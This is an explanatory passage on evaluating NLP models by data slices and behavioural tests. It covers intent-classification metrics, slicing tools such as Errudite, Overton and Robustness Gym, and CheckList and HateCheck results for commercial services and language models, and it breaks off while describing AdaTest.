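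Accuracy on a predicted-intent slice is the model's precision for that intent, and accuracy on a true-intent slice is its recall. Precision is useful for some decisions, such as whether to cancel a subscription without asking for confirmation. But only recall measures how often customers who want to cancel get the right response.

The mistake is easy to make with a live system because its logs contain a predicted intent for every message but a true intent only for labelled messages. Developers have to label some messages from every predicted intent, treating the intents as strata, since labelling more from the predicted-cancel slice alone would not help.

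Confusions of this kind are common in real messages. In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected the first messages that users sent over 15 days to the live chatbots of a mattress shop, a fitness supplements seller and an online gaming company. One user of the mattress chatbot wrote "20 % discount available on emi", where "emi" is a common abbreviation for payment by instalments. The correct intent was *offers*, but all four commercial or open-source platforms in the test chose the intent for instalments. A slice of messages predicted as *offers* would have left this one out.

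The researchers tested these platforms and a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The best overall accuracy on each dataset was in the low 70s. On messages that fit one of the chatbot's intents, the best scores on the three datasets were 73.5%, 84.0% and 66.5%. Earlier work had reported over 90% on datasets written by crowd workers.

Annotators agreed on the true intent of 75.8%, 80.0% and 73.4% of the messages in the three datasets, and domain experts settled the rest. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to intents with unclear or overlapping definitions. For example, the mattress chatbot had one intent for offers in general and another for its 100-night trial offer. If annotators divide such messages inconsistently, the error rates of both slices depend partly on who labelled them.

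### How wrong members hide a weakness

A slicing function's precision, p, is the fraction of the inputs it selects that really belong to the slice. If wrongly included inputs have an error rate of r, then

measured error = p · e + (1 − p) · r

With a precision of 70%, a true slice error rate of 40% and an error rate of 3% on the wrongly included inputs, the measured error rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 3% = 28.9%. If the wrongly included inputs have the same error rate as the other inputs, the measured gap is the precision times the true gap. Here it shrinks from 37 percentage points to 25.9. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) describes the same effect in social science, where treating a classifier's most likely category as the true one shrinks differences between groups towards zero.

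Rare slices suffer most. Suppose a tagger finds 90% of the members of a slice and wrongly accepts 1% of all other inputs. With the same error rates as before, the results depend heavily on the slice share:

| Slice share | Precision of the tagger | Measured error rate (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 37% |
| 2% | 65% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 6% |

For the rarest slice, about eleven of every twelve selected inputs don't belong to it, and the weakness almost vanishes.

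SemSlicer's results fit this pattern. Its best automatic version averaged an F1 of 85.4% on a hate-speech detection test, where each slice made up 12% to 15% of the data, and 56.8% on online comments, where the slices made up 0.5% to 2.9%. The hate-speech examples were written for the test, so they were probably also easier to tag. The low scores on the comments are partly due to mistakes by the crowd workers whose tags were treated as correct. The researchers read 40 comments that had been counted as wrongly included in a slice and judged that 24 did belong, such as comments that mentioned "scripture" but lacked the tag for Christianity.

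SemSlicer found large weaknesses even though it put some examples in the wrong slice. Seven of the 26 slices had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole, and so did SemSlicer's versions of all seven. But SemSlicer's versions understated the weakness in five of them. For example, a toxicity classifier's error rate on comments that mention Black people was 25.0% when crowd workers' tags defined the slice and 21.0% when SemSlicer's did, compared with 6.5% on all comments.

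SemSlicer also produced one false alarm. Accuracy on hate-speech examples about gay people was 70.6%, slightly above the overall 69.4%, but it was only 63.8% on the examples SemSlicer selected for this slice. A tagger can make a slice look weak by wrongly including difficult examples or leaving out easy ones.

These errors are especially misleading when they depend on something that also affects the model's performance. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes how a common method of guessing voters' race from surname and address labels Black and Hispanic voters as White more often in richer and more educated neighbourhoods, which biases estimates of racial gaps in turnout and income. Similarly, a tagger may recognise plainly worded reports of lost cards, which the bank's assistant also handles well. Suppose the tagger finds 60% of all lost-card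 reports, and the assistant errs on 30% of those it finds and 55% of those it misses. The true error rate is 40%, but the measured rate is 30%, even if every selected message belongs to the slice.

Low precision is easy to correct because the people who judge the model's answers can also mark whether each input belongs to the slice, and developers can discard those that don't. Missed members are harder to find because they are scattered among all the inputs the tagger rejected. If the tagger outputs a score, developers can check inputs just below the threshold, but this will not reveal members that score far below it.

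### Definitions that others can reproduce

A slice described only in words can mean different things to different people. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Errudite* with ten researchers and engineers who had built question-answering models. The study used BiDAF, a model that answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. BiDAF's creators had sorted 50 of its errors by hand, and one category was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model selects slightly too much or too little text.

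Participants read that description and wrote a query to find all such errors in the full validation set. On average, they rated their confidence that they had matched the original category at 4.8 out of 5, yet their groups contained anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. One participant allowed the model's answer to be off by up to two words or punctuation marks at each end, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer.

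The tool Errudite has a query language for defining slices. To select long questions, a user has to write something like "more than 20 tokens", where tokens are the words and punctuation marks that the software counts. Other researchers can then apply the same query to another model. The query may still be a poor definition of what the user had in mind, but people can see what it includes and disagree about it.

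The tool applies queries to correct answers as well as errors, which changed the participants' view of one popular explanation for BiDAF's errors. Four of the ten thought that BiDAF was often distracted by other names of the right type, such as a second person in a paragraph when the question asks "who". Wu and colleagues found 192 errors that fit this description, or 5.7% of all errors. But the presence of possible distractors hardly affected accuracy. BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 80% of questions whose answer was a named entity, and to 79% of those where the paragraph also contained another entity of the same type.

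Accuracy rose to 88% when the researchers also required the model's answer to be of the right type. This figure is less informative because that requirement depends on the model's output and removes many wrong answers by definition, as slicing by predicted intent does.

The researchers then replaced the distracting name in each of the 192 errors with a meaningless symbol. BiDAF's answer became correct in 48% of cases, changed to another wrong answer in 29%, and stayed in the same place in 23%. So distractors contributed to many of these errors, even though questions with distractors were not a weak slice.

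### Slices in production at Apple

Overton, the Apple system that Ré and colleagues described in 2019, shows how a company can use slices in daily work. Their running example is a product that answers factual questions such as "how tall is the president of the united states?" The product has to find the names in the question, match them to database entries, recognise that the intent is height, and work out which person the question is about. An error in any of these steps can make the answer wrong, so engineers need to know which step fails as well as which queries fail.

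Engineers attach tags to examples in Overton's data file. Some tags mark whether an example is for training or testing, and engineers can add others, such as when or how an example got its label. Overton reports accuracy, precision and recall, or a confusion matrix, separately for each tag. If a subset is particularly important, such as nutrition-related queries, an engineer can also declare its tag to be a slice, and Overton then gives the model some extra capacity to learn it.

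Ré and colleagues say that production applications commonly have hundreds of important subsets, some of which may contain only about 0.1% of queries. An engineer responsible for one of these subsets looks through the application's logs, defines the subset, and corrects or adds labels where the results are poor. Ré and colleagues treat the engineers' definitions as imperfect, and their system, Overton, trains the model to recognise slice membership so that it can generalise beyond the examples the engineers tagged.

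Their most striking result is a gain of over 50 F1 points, with the same training data, on a slice of "complex but rare disambiguations", where the system has to decide which of several things a query refers to. They don't give the slice's size or its score before the change, so the gain is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues, who developed the training method, mention production gains of up to 40 points.

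Four products made 40%, 65%, 72% and 82% fewer errors overall with Overton than with their previous systems. Overton also changed many other things, including how models learned several tasks together and combined conflicting labels, so it's impossible to tell how much slices contributed. Between 80% and 99% of the training labels in these products came from automatic or otherwise imperfect sources, but people checked the validation data by hand.

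### Slices in a general toolkit

Robustness Gym makes similar methods available for many models and tasks. In Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, the word "slice" covers any collection of examples for evaluation, which the toolkit can create in four ways:

- Subpopulations are existing inputs with a shared property, such as film reviews under 50 words.
- Transformations are edited inputs, for example with synonyms in place of some words.
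- Attacks are edits chosen to make the model fail, such as a meaningless string at the end of a review.
- Evaluation sets are separate datasets, either existing ones or new examples that people write.

Only subpopulations are slices in the sense used here, because the other methods change the inputs or bring in new ones.

The toolkit builds a subpopulation in two steps. First, it runs any slow analysis, such as finding named entities, and stores the results with each input. A "slice builder" then selects inputs using their text and the stored results. Developers can try many slice definitions without repeating the analysis, and they can reuse the model's predictions because the inputs haven't changed. A builder can select inputs that contain a phrase, divide inputs by length, or take the top 10% on any score. If the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a developer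 could select the pairs that differ most in length. Developers can save their slices as a versioned collection and run every new model on it.

Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit on a commercial sentiment model at Salesforce in a three-hour session with a member of its team. The team was mainly worried about bias, so they began with nine words related to identity and found no drop in performance. They then tried words related to particular topics and found drops of up to 18%. Performance fell significantly on 12 of the 172 subpopulations tested, though some drops could be due to chance. Typing errors and paraphrases reduced performance by 6%, and switching to a public sentiment dataset reduced it by 5%.

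A second study covered entity linking, which matches names in a text to Wikipedia entries. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the system has to recognise a car maker and a city. On news articles, Google's F1 score was 54.1% for sentences in which every name had a capital letter and 38.2% for those in which none did. Microsoft's fell from 66.0% to 35.7%, while Amazon's was stable. A simple rule that always chose the most popular matching entry beat all three commercial systems overall by 1.7 points.

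An academic system called Bootleg performed best and most consistently across slices of Wikipedia sentences. But the researchers took those slices from the paper that introduced Bootleg, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured it. One of them, Christopher Ré, also co-wrote that paper.

The third study compared seven methods of summarising news articles. Some slices were defined using a reference summary written by a person. All seven methods did worst on one of these slices, the articles whose reference summary left out the most material. Methods that copy whole sentences scored at least nine points lower when the important information came late in the article, while Pegasus, which writes new sentences, lost only 5.9 points. Otherwise, very different methods tended to do badly on the same slices. The researchers suspect that the score, which counts words shared with the reference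 summary, misses some real differences between methods. A low score on a slice can therefore result from flaws in the scoring as well as in the model.

### Slices that nobody thinks of

All these methods measure only the slices that someone thinks to define. The Salesforce team had already checked how its model responded to mentions of race, gender and religion, but the largest drops were on ordinary topics. People may also be unsure what they mean by a slice until they see its members. A researcher who used SemSlicer to find texts about gender got many that merely contained "he" or "she". After reading them, the researcher realised that the texts of interest were about imbalances of power.

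A list of intents can also leave out most of what users write. In the three chatbot datasets that Arora and colleagues collected, 1,413 of 2,371 messages (60%) fitted none of the intents. All received the same "out of scope" label, including messages in non-Latin scripts and messages that mixed languages, so slicing by intent can't show how these groups differ. One mattress shop customer asked how the shop would deliver during a lockdown. The chatbot had no intent for that question, and all four platforms treated it as a request to check whether the shop delivered to a particular postcode.

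## How does CheckList test a language capability, and what has the method found?

Developers who have too few inputs from a slice to measure performance on it can write more. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 with free software, is a systematic method for writing these inputs. It follows behavioural testing in software engineering, where testers check a program's output for chosen inputs without looking at its code. Because CheckList users don't need access to a model's training data or internal workings, they can run the same tests on a company's paid service and on a model they trained themselves.

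### Capabilities and test types

CheckList users fill in a table. Each row is a capability, a language skill that the task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typing errors, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (working out whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The columns are three types of test:

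- A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple labelled examples that checks one behaviour. A sentiment model should call "The food is not poor" positive or neutral.
- An invariance test (INV) changes an input in a way that should leave the prediction unchanged. If a tweet asks an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, replacing Cuba with Canada should not affect its sentiment.
- A directional expectation test (DIR) changes an input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

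Part of the table for Google's commercial sentiment service looks like this, with failure rates in the cells:

| Capability | MFT | INV | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | none |
| Negation | 76.4% | none | none |

INV and DIR tests need no labels because both compare two predictions by the same model, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled airline tweets. To ignore small fluctuations, they counted an INV case as a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, and a DIR case as a failure only if the sentiment score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1.

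INV and DIR tests can show that a model is inconsistent, but not that its predictions are right. For example, a model that called every tweet neutral would pass both the Cuba test and the "You are lame" test. MFTs can show that predictions are right, at least for simple cases. They need labels, but a template lets one person label hundreds of sentences with a single decision.

### A negation test from template to failure rate

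Suppose a tester wants to know whether a sentiment model understands that a negation can reverse a positive verb. The tester writes one example, "I didn't love the food", and decides that its label is negative. The next step is to turn the example into a template with slots:

```
I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

NEGATION = didn't, can't say I, ...
POS_VERB = love, like, ...
THING    = food, flight, service, ...
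```

The software can suggest words for the lists. If the tester leaves out the verb, as in "I really {mask} the flight", RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that can predict missing words, suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", among others. The tester sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists, which can be reused in other tests.

The software generates a sentence for every combination of entries from the lists. Five negations, ten verbs and ten things would give 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 sentences, all labeled *negative*. The tester runs the model on them, counts the predictions that are not negative, and divides by the number of sentences to get the failure rate. Google's failure rate of 76.4% would mean 382 failures out of 500.

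These 500 sentences contain less information than 500 customer messages would, because they differ in only a few words. If a model fails on one sentence containing "can't say I", it will probably fail on all 100 that contain it. The failure rate therefore depends on what the tester puts in the lists. Suppose a model handles every sentence with "didn't" correctly and fails on every sentence with "can't say I". With just those two phrases, its failure rate is 50%. Adding three more phrases that it always fails on raises the rate to 80%, although the model is the same.

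Ribeiro and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they gave a version of BERT short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2%. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. A single failure rate for this template would mostly reflect the mix of names and jobs, and would hide the model's reliance on a stereotype.

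The tester's one decision about the label also matters more than usual. "I can't say I love the food" might express mild disappointment or indifference, and any doubt about its label applies to all 100 sentences with that phrase.

### Sentiment models in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training them on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Most of the test sentences were about air travel, because the companies listed social media as a use for their services. The table shows failure rates in per cent for some of the published tests, which the researchers selected for their high failure rates.

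| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFT: clearly positive or negative adjective or verb | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| INV: change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| DIR: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| MFT: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| MFT: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
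| MFT: negated praise with neutral words in between | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| MFT: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

The commercial services handled plain praise and complaints fairly well, but failed almost completely when the negation came at the end of the sentence or was separated from the word it negated, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

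In the last row, the failures of BERT and RoBERTa reflect a missing label much more than a misunderstanding of "not". The correct answer is *neutral*, but SST-2 taught these models only two labels. The researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of *positive* was between one third and two thirds, a range that nothing in the training encouraged the models to use. BERT and RoBERTa also failed on 94.6% and 81.8%, respectively, of neutral sentences with no negation, such as "The company is Australian." The commercial services do have a neutral category, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. Excluding tests that depend on *neutral*, BERT and RoBERTa did better than all three services on almost every test, even though they had learned from film reviews.

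The researchers also tested BERT and RoBERTa on deciding whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Both models had about 91% accuracy on the standard data, which is above human accuracy. But RoBERTa treated 34.4% of pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" as duplicates, and BERT did so for 98.0%. When one question asked about a person's life before becoming an agent and the other asked about their life afterward, RoBERTa made no mistakes, while BERT got every pair wrong.

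Negation results were just as uneven. RoBERTa always distinguished "a biased person" from "a person who is not biased", but in 88.6% of cases it failed to recognise that "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative" mean the same thing. A capability therefore covers several behaviours, and one failure rate can't describe it. Reversing the order of the two questions should never change the prediction, but it did for 4.4% of pairs with BERT and 2.2% with RoBERTa.

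### Real sentences with a negation

The negation failures look surprising given another result from the same paper. About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain some form of negation. BERT was 91.5% accurate on those sentences and 92.7% on the full set, while RoBERTa was 93.9% and 94.8% accurate. By the identity for averages, their accuracy on sentences without negation was about 93.0% and 95.0%. A developer who measured this slice would have found a gap of one or two points and concluded that negation was not a major problem.

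Both results can be true because the slice and the tests contain different sentences. A real review with "not" usually has other words that reveal the writer's opinion, and the negation may not affect the label. Templates remove such clues, so the model has to get the negation right. Difficult forms of negation may also be uncommon in real reviews. If BERT failed on real sentences with a late negation as often as it did in the test (84.8%), such sentences could make up at most 10% of the negation slice, or 1.8% of all sentences in the set, because the error rate on the whole slice was 8.5%.

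The test sentences were also about air travel instead of films, but this can't explain much of the difference, because BERT made no errors on simple airline sentences with a clearly positive or negative word.

The natural slice is better for estimating how many of a company's customers get a wrong answer, provided its data resembles the company's traffic. The constructed test is better for learning whether the model can handle the grammar when no other cue reveals the answer. This matters if the traffic may change, or if the few messages that depend on a "not" are important, such as "I did not authorise this payment". Developers can connect the two results by collecting real sentences of the form that failed. This may take a lot of reading, since Yang and colleagues judged most of CheckList's tests hard to turn into rules for selecting existing text.

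### Does the method help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList in a session of about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own collections of examples, including one for negation, and added examples whenever it fixed a bug. In the session, the team came up with about 30 tests, and the researchers helped build about 20. Some of the tests covered things the researchers had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou", wishes like "I wish it was good", and complaints that depend on expectations, like "There was no AC".

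The team reported many previously unknown bugs and said it would adopt the method. The paper doesn't give the number of bugs, and there was no comparison with five hours of the team's usual testing. The session shows that a well-tested product still had failures that its makers could find in that time, but not how much CheckList helped them do it.

In the second study, eighteen people with some training in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. A control group of six worked without guidance, another group received descriptions of the capabilities, and the third also received templates and RoBERTa's suggestions. All participants wrote only MFTs. They rated each bug from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use), and the last row of the table shows the number of bugs rated 3 or more.

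| Average per person | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities, the simplest part of CheckList, seems to have helped most. It accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 additional bugs. Templates produced far more examples but only 0.7 more bugs, and with six people in each group, that last difference could easily be chance. Participants without guidance mostly tested vocabulary, synonyms and typing errors, and none tested negation or coreference. The severity ratings were subjective, but someone who had written no tests rated the bugs almost identically overall.

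A list of capabilities can also give false confidence. All three commercial services passed a fairness test by correctly labeling sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues comment that this shows only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". AdaTest, a later tool that uses a language model to help write tests, found failures that CheckList's tests had missed, even within the capabilities those tests covered.

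### HateCheck, a full suite for one task

CheckList's users choose and check their own tests. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) took more care over both steps in *HATECHECK*, which covers one task, deciding whether a short text is hate speech. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. They chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems remove counter-speech, in which someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

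This gave the researchers a list of 59 functions, their word for specific behaviours such as recognising a threat. They dropped functions where people disagree about the right answer, such as hateful jokes, and those that need context beyond one English text. Of the 29 that remained, 18 concern kinds of hate and 11 concern harmless texts that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants".

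The researchers wrote 3,901 cases, most of them from 460 templates with a slot for one of seven groups or for a slur. Five trained annotators judged each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label on all but 22. The researchers removed those 22 and every other case from the same templates, leaving 3,728. This largely answers the concern that one person's doubtful decision can mislabel every case from a template.

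They tested two commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat, and two versions of BERT trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the two commercial services' accuracy, in per cent, on some of the functions.

| Function | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit strong dislike of a group | hateful | 98.6 | 7.9 |
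| Implicit insult ("[group] belong in a zoo") | hateful | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate expressed with a negation ("[group] lives do not matter") | hateful | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | not hateful | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | not hateful | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | not hateful | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless swearing | not hateful | 98.0 | 100.0 |

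The two rows on negation are most useful together. Perspective got nearly all the hateful sentences right and nearly all the harmless ones wrong, because it flagged almost everything that combined a group's name with a hostile word. SiftNinja did the reverse because it flagged very little. Someone who tested only the harmless sentences would have concluded that SiftNinja understood negation very well, but on the two functions combined, each system was right about half the time.

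Perspective's overall accuracy was 76.6%, and the two BERT models scored 63.2% and 60.2%. A program that called every text hateful would have scored 68.8%, the share of hateful cases in the suite. But these overall figures have little meaning outside HateCheck. Only 5% to 6% of the tweets used to train the BERT models were hateful. Reweighting Perspective's results to a 5% hateful share would give an accuracy of about 50%, but that would also be wrong, because it assumes that all harmless posts are as confusing as HateCheck's contrasts, which the researchers wrote to resemble hate.

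HateCheck's templates also let the same sentences be tested with different groups. The BERT model trained on one collection of tweets was correct on 34.9% of the cases about women, but on 69% to 74% of those about each of the other groups. The BERT model trained on the other collection did worst on cases about disabled people, getting 37.1% right. Since the two models had the same design, the training data probably caused much of the difference between their results.

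*MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) provides similar suites in ten more languages, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers adapted the English cases and replaced idioms that would not translate. The templates needed extra slots in languages such as German, where the form of a group's name depends on gender, number and case. The researchers trained a model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese data, and its F1 scores on held-out data were higher than the papers that introduced the datasets had reported. Yet it recognised negated hate as harmless in only 10.0% (Hindi) to 43.6% (Mandarin) of cases, and in no more than about 36% in the three languages it had trained on.

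*SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the approach to Southeast Asian languages, with 22 to 27 tests for each. It leaves out some English tests, such as those for reclaimed slurs, where the language has no equivalent, so the overall scores for different languages don't all cover the same functions.

### The same tests on language models

General-purpose language models can classify hate speech from an instruction, with no special training. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three small models this way, all at least a year old at the time. On HateCheck, the best of them, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, misclassified 36.95% of negated hate, 70.71% of reclaimed slurs and 93.75% of counter-speech that quotes hate. It did far better than Perspective on negated hate (96.2%) but worse on counter-speech that quotes hate (84.4%).

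The wording of the instruction affected these results. When the researchers told another model, Mistral, that some offensive statements are not hate speech, its error rate on misleading but harmless cases fell from 34.8% to 23.3%, though it also missed more hate speech with disguised spellings.

They also note that a model can pass a public test such as HateCheck because its training data included the answers. They suspected this of Llama 3 because it did best on HateCheck when the instruction contained no definition of hate speech.

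Newer models make far fewer errors. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models from Chinese companies in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 68.9% for Perspective, calculated from the original study's figures. One of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, was still weak on counter-speech and flagged 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate.

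The gap for women has shrunk but not disappeared. Wang and Song compared results on 325 hateful templates worded identically for all seven groups. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Because women are one group in seven, an extra 8.3 points for them adds only about 1.2 points to the average miss rate, so the weakness is easy to overlook. Memorised answers are an unlikely cause, since they would tend to close the gap.

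The researchers then gave the models HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but these changes were small enough to be chance. With the definition, Hy4 began to miss hate against immigrants that it had previously caught. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's explanations sometimes cited that omission.

Some of the remaining errors reflect disagreement about what hate speech is. All four models' answers differed from HateCheck's labels on 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels them harmless because they don't target a protected group, but many people would want a moderator to remove them. When models are right on 19 of 20 cases, a tester should read the failures before treating accuracy as a measure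 of ability.

### Do the weaknesses appear in other text?

HateCheck's cases average about nine words and are deliberately unambiguous, unlike much of what people post. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues report tests on other kinds of text. In 2024 they sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. They used four existing datasets, which included long comments from news sites and machine-written hate that avoids slurs and obvious insults.

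They found several of the same weaknesses. The services tended to flag counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. The researchers also ran a kind of invariance test, replacing the name of a dominant group in neutral sentences with that of a marginalised one. They concluded that the services often relied on the group's name to predict hate. In the most extreme case, Google's service marked 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, though only 200 were.

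But the rates were very different. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless texts among the long comments and 1.2% in the machine-written data, compared with 51.8% of HateCheck's harmless cases. It also missed 75.4% of the hate in the machine-written data, though it had caught 85% of HateCheck's implicit insults. Someone relying on the HateCheck result would have overestimated false alarms and greatly underestimated missed cases.

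The two studies used different versions and settings of Perspective, so the nature of the text is not the only possible reason. Perspective's AUC on the machine-written data was 82.9%, much higher than its accuracy of 61.6%. This suggests that it often scored hateful texts higher than non-hateful ones, but not high enough to cross the threshold.

Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to test with templates because their meaning depends on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models, along with Perspective, on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs and had been judged by at least five members of the relevant community. The systems' agreement with the community's majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means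 perfect agreement.

About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the instructions. The worst, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots rather than posts.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the high scores in Wang and Song's study, partly because they come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The community members also assumed that the author belonged to the group, while the posts may contain little evidence of that. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from missing information, which a better understanding of language would not supply. HateCheck avoids this problem by including only cases with a clear label, but moderators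 can't choose their cases that way.

### Negation in 2026

Current language models still make mistakes with negation if the question is unusual enough. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, 2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid correctly answers the second. They counted only pairs where the model had answered the first question correctly, so a wrong answer to the second could not be due to a lack of knowledge. In CheckList's terms, this is a directional test because the answer has to change.

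The questions came from six existing datasets covering general facts, reasoning about fictional people and places, and the contents of images. A program inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each one. The researchers then used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, to check whether each result was grammatical, unambiguous and a true negation of the original, and discarded the 17% that failed. Many of the rejected questions used "never", which can add a reference to time. This left 105,048 pairs, and about half became the test set.

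| Model | Repeated its answer under negation | Accuracy on original questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 44.8% |

Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their figures cover four datasets instead of six. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each answer, including its own, was a repeat. Its judgments matched the majority of three human judges on 98% of a sample of answers from one of the Gemma models.

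When the models changed their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right type, such as another city. They repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the open models' internal computations and found that a negation reduces support for the original answer and promotes an alternative. If the original answer has strong support, the reduction may not be enough to change it.

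Another possible explanation is that the model assumes the user made a mistake. Hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain, and "Madrid" might be a helpful reply to someone who mistyped the question. The link with confidence doesn't rule this out, since a model that is sure of an answer would also have more reason to suspect a mistake. The checks during construction didn't remove odd questions, because the judge was instructed to accept grammatical questions that would be unusual in conversation. The failure rates of 37% to 71% are therefore very weak evidence of how often people get a wrong answer because a model overlooked a "not".

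The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the word "not". To learn how a model handles negation in a particular application, a tester needs templates that copy the forms its users write, which means reading some of their messages first.

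## Can a language model write the tests?

People who write tests by hand can only look for failures they have thought of, and they work slowly. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that one annotator needs about an hour to write five to seven templates for one or two capabilities. A language model can write hundreds of test sentences in a few minutes, but many of them will be wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool, AdaTest, therefore has a language model propose tests and a person decide which ones are right (*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, 2022).

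### How AdaTest works

A test in AdaTest pairs an input with an expectation, for example that a sentiment model should not classify "I am a racial minority" as negative. Each test also gets a failure score, which measures how badly the model failed or how close it came to failing. In this example, the score is the probability the model assigns to *negative*.

Users keep their tests in a tree of topics, which works like folders on a computer. A topic called *Sensitive* might contain *Racial* and *Immigration*. One round of testing has five steps:

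1. The user opens a topic that contains a few tests. The model may pass all of them.
2. AdaTest picks seven tests from the topic and lists them in a prompt for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It favours tests with high failure scores and puts the highest last, where they influence the output most. To keep the suggestions varied, it adds random noise to the scores, skips some tests at random and avoids tests that resemble those already picked.
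3. GPT-3 continues the list with one new test. AdaTest repeats this, typically until it has 25 to 150 suggestions.
4. AdaTest runs the tested model on every suggestion and sorts the results by failure score.
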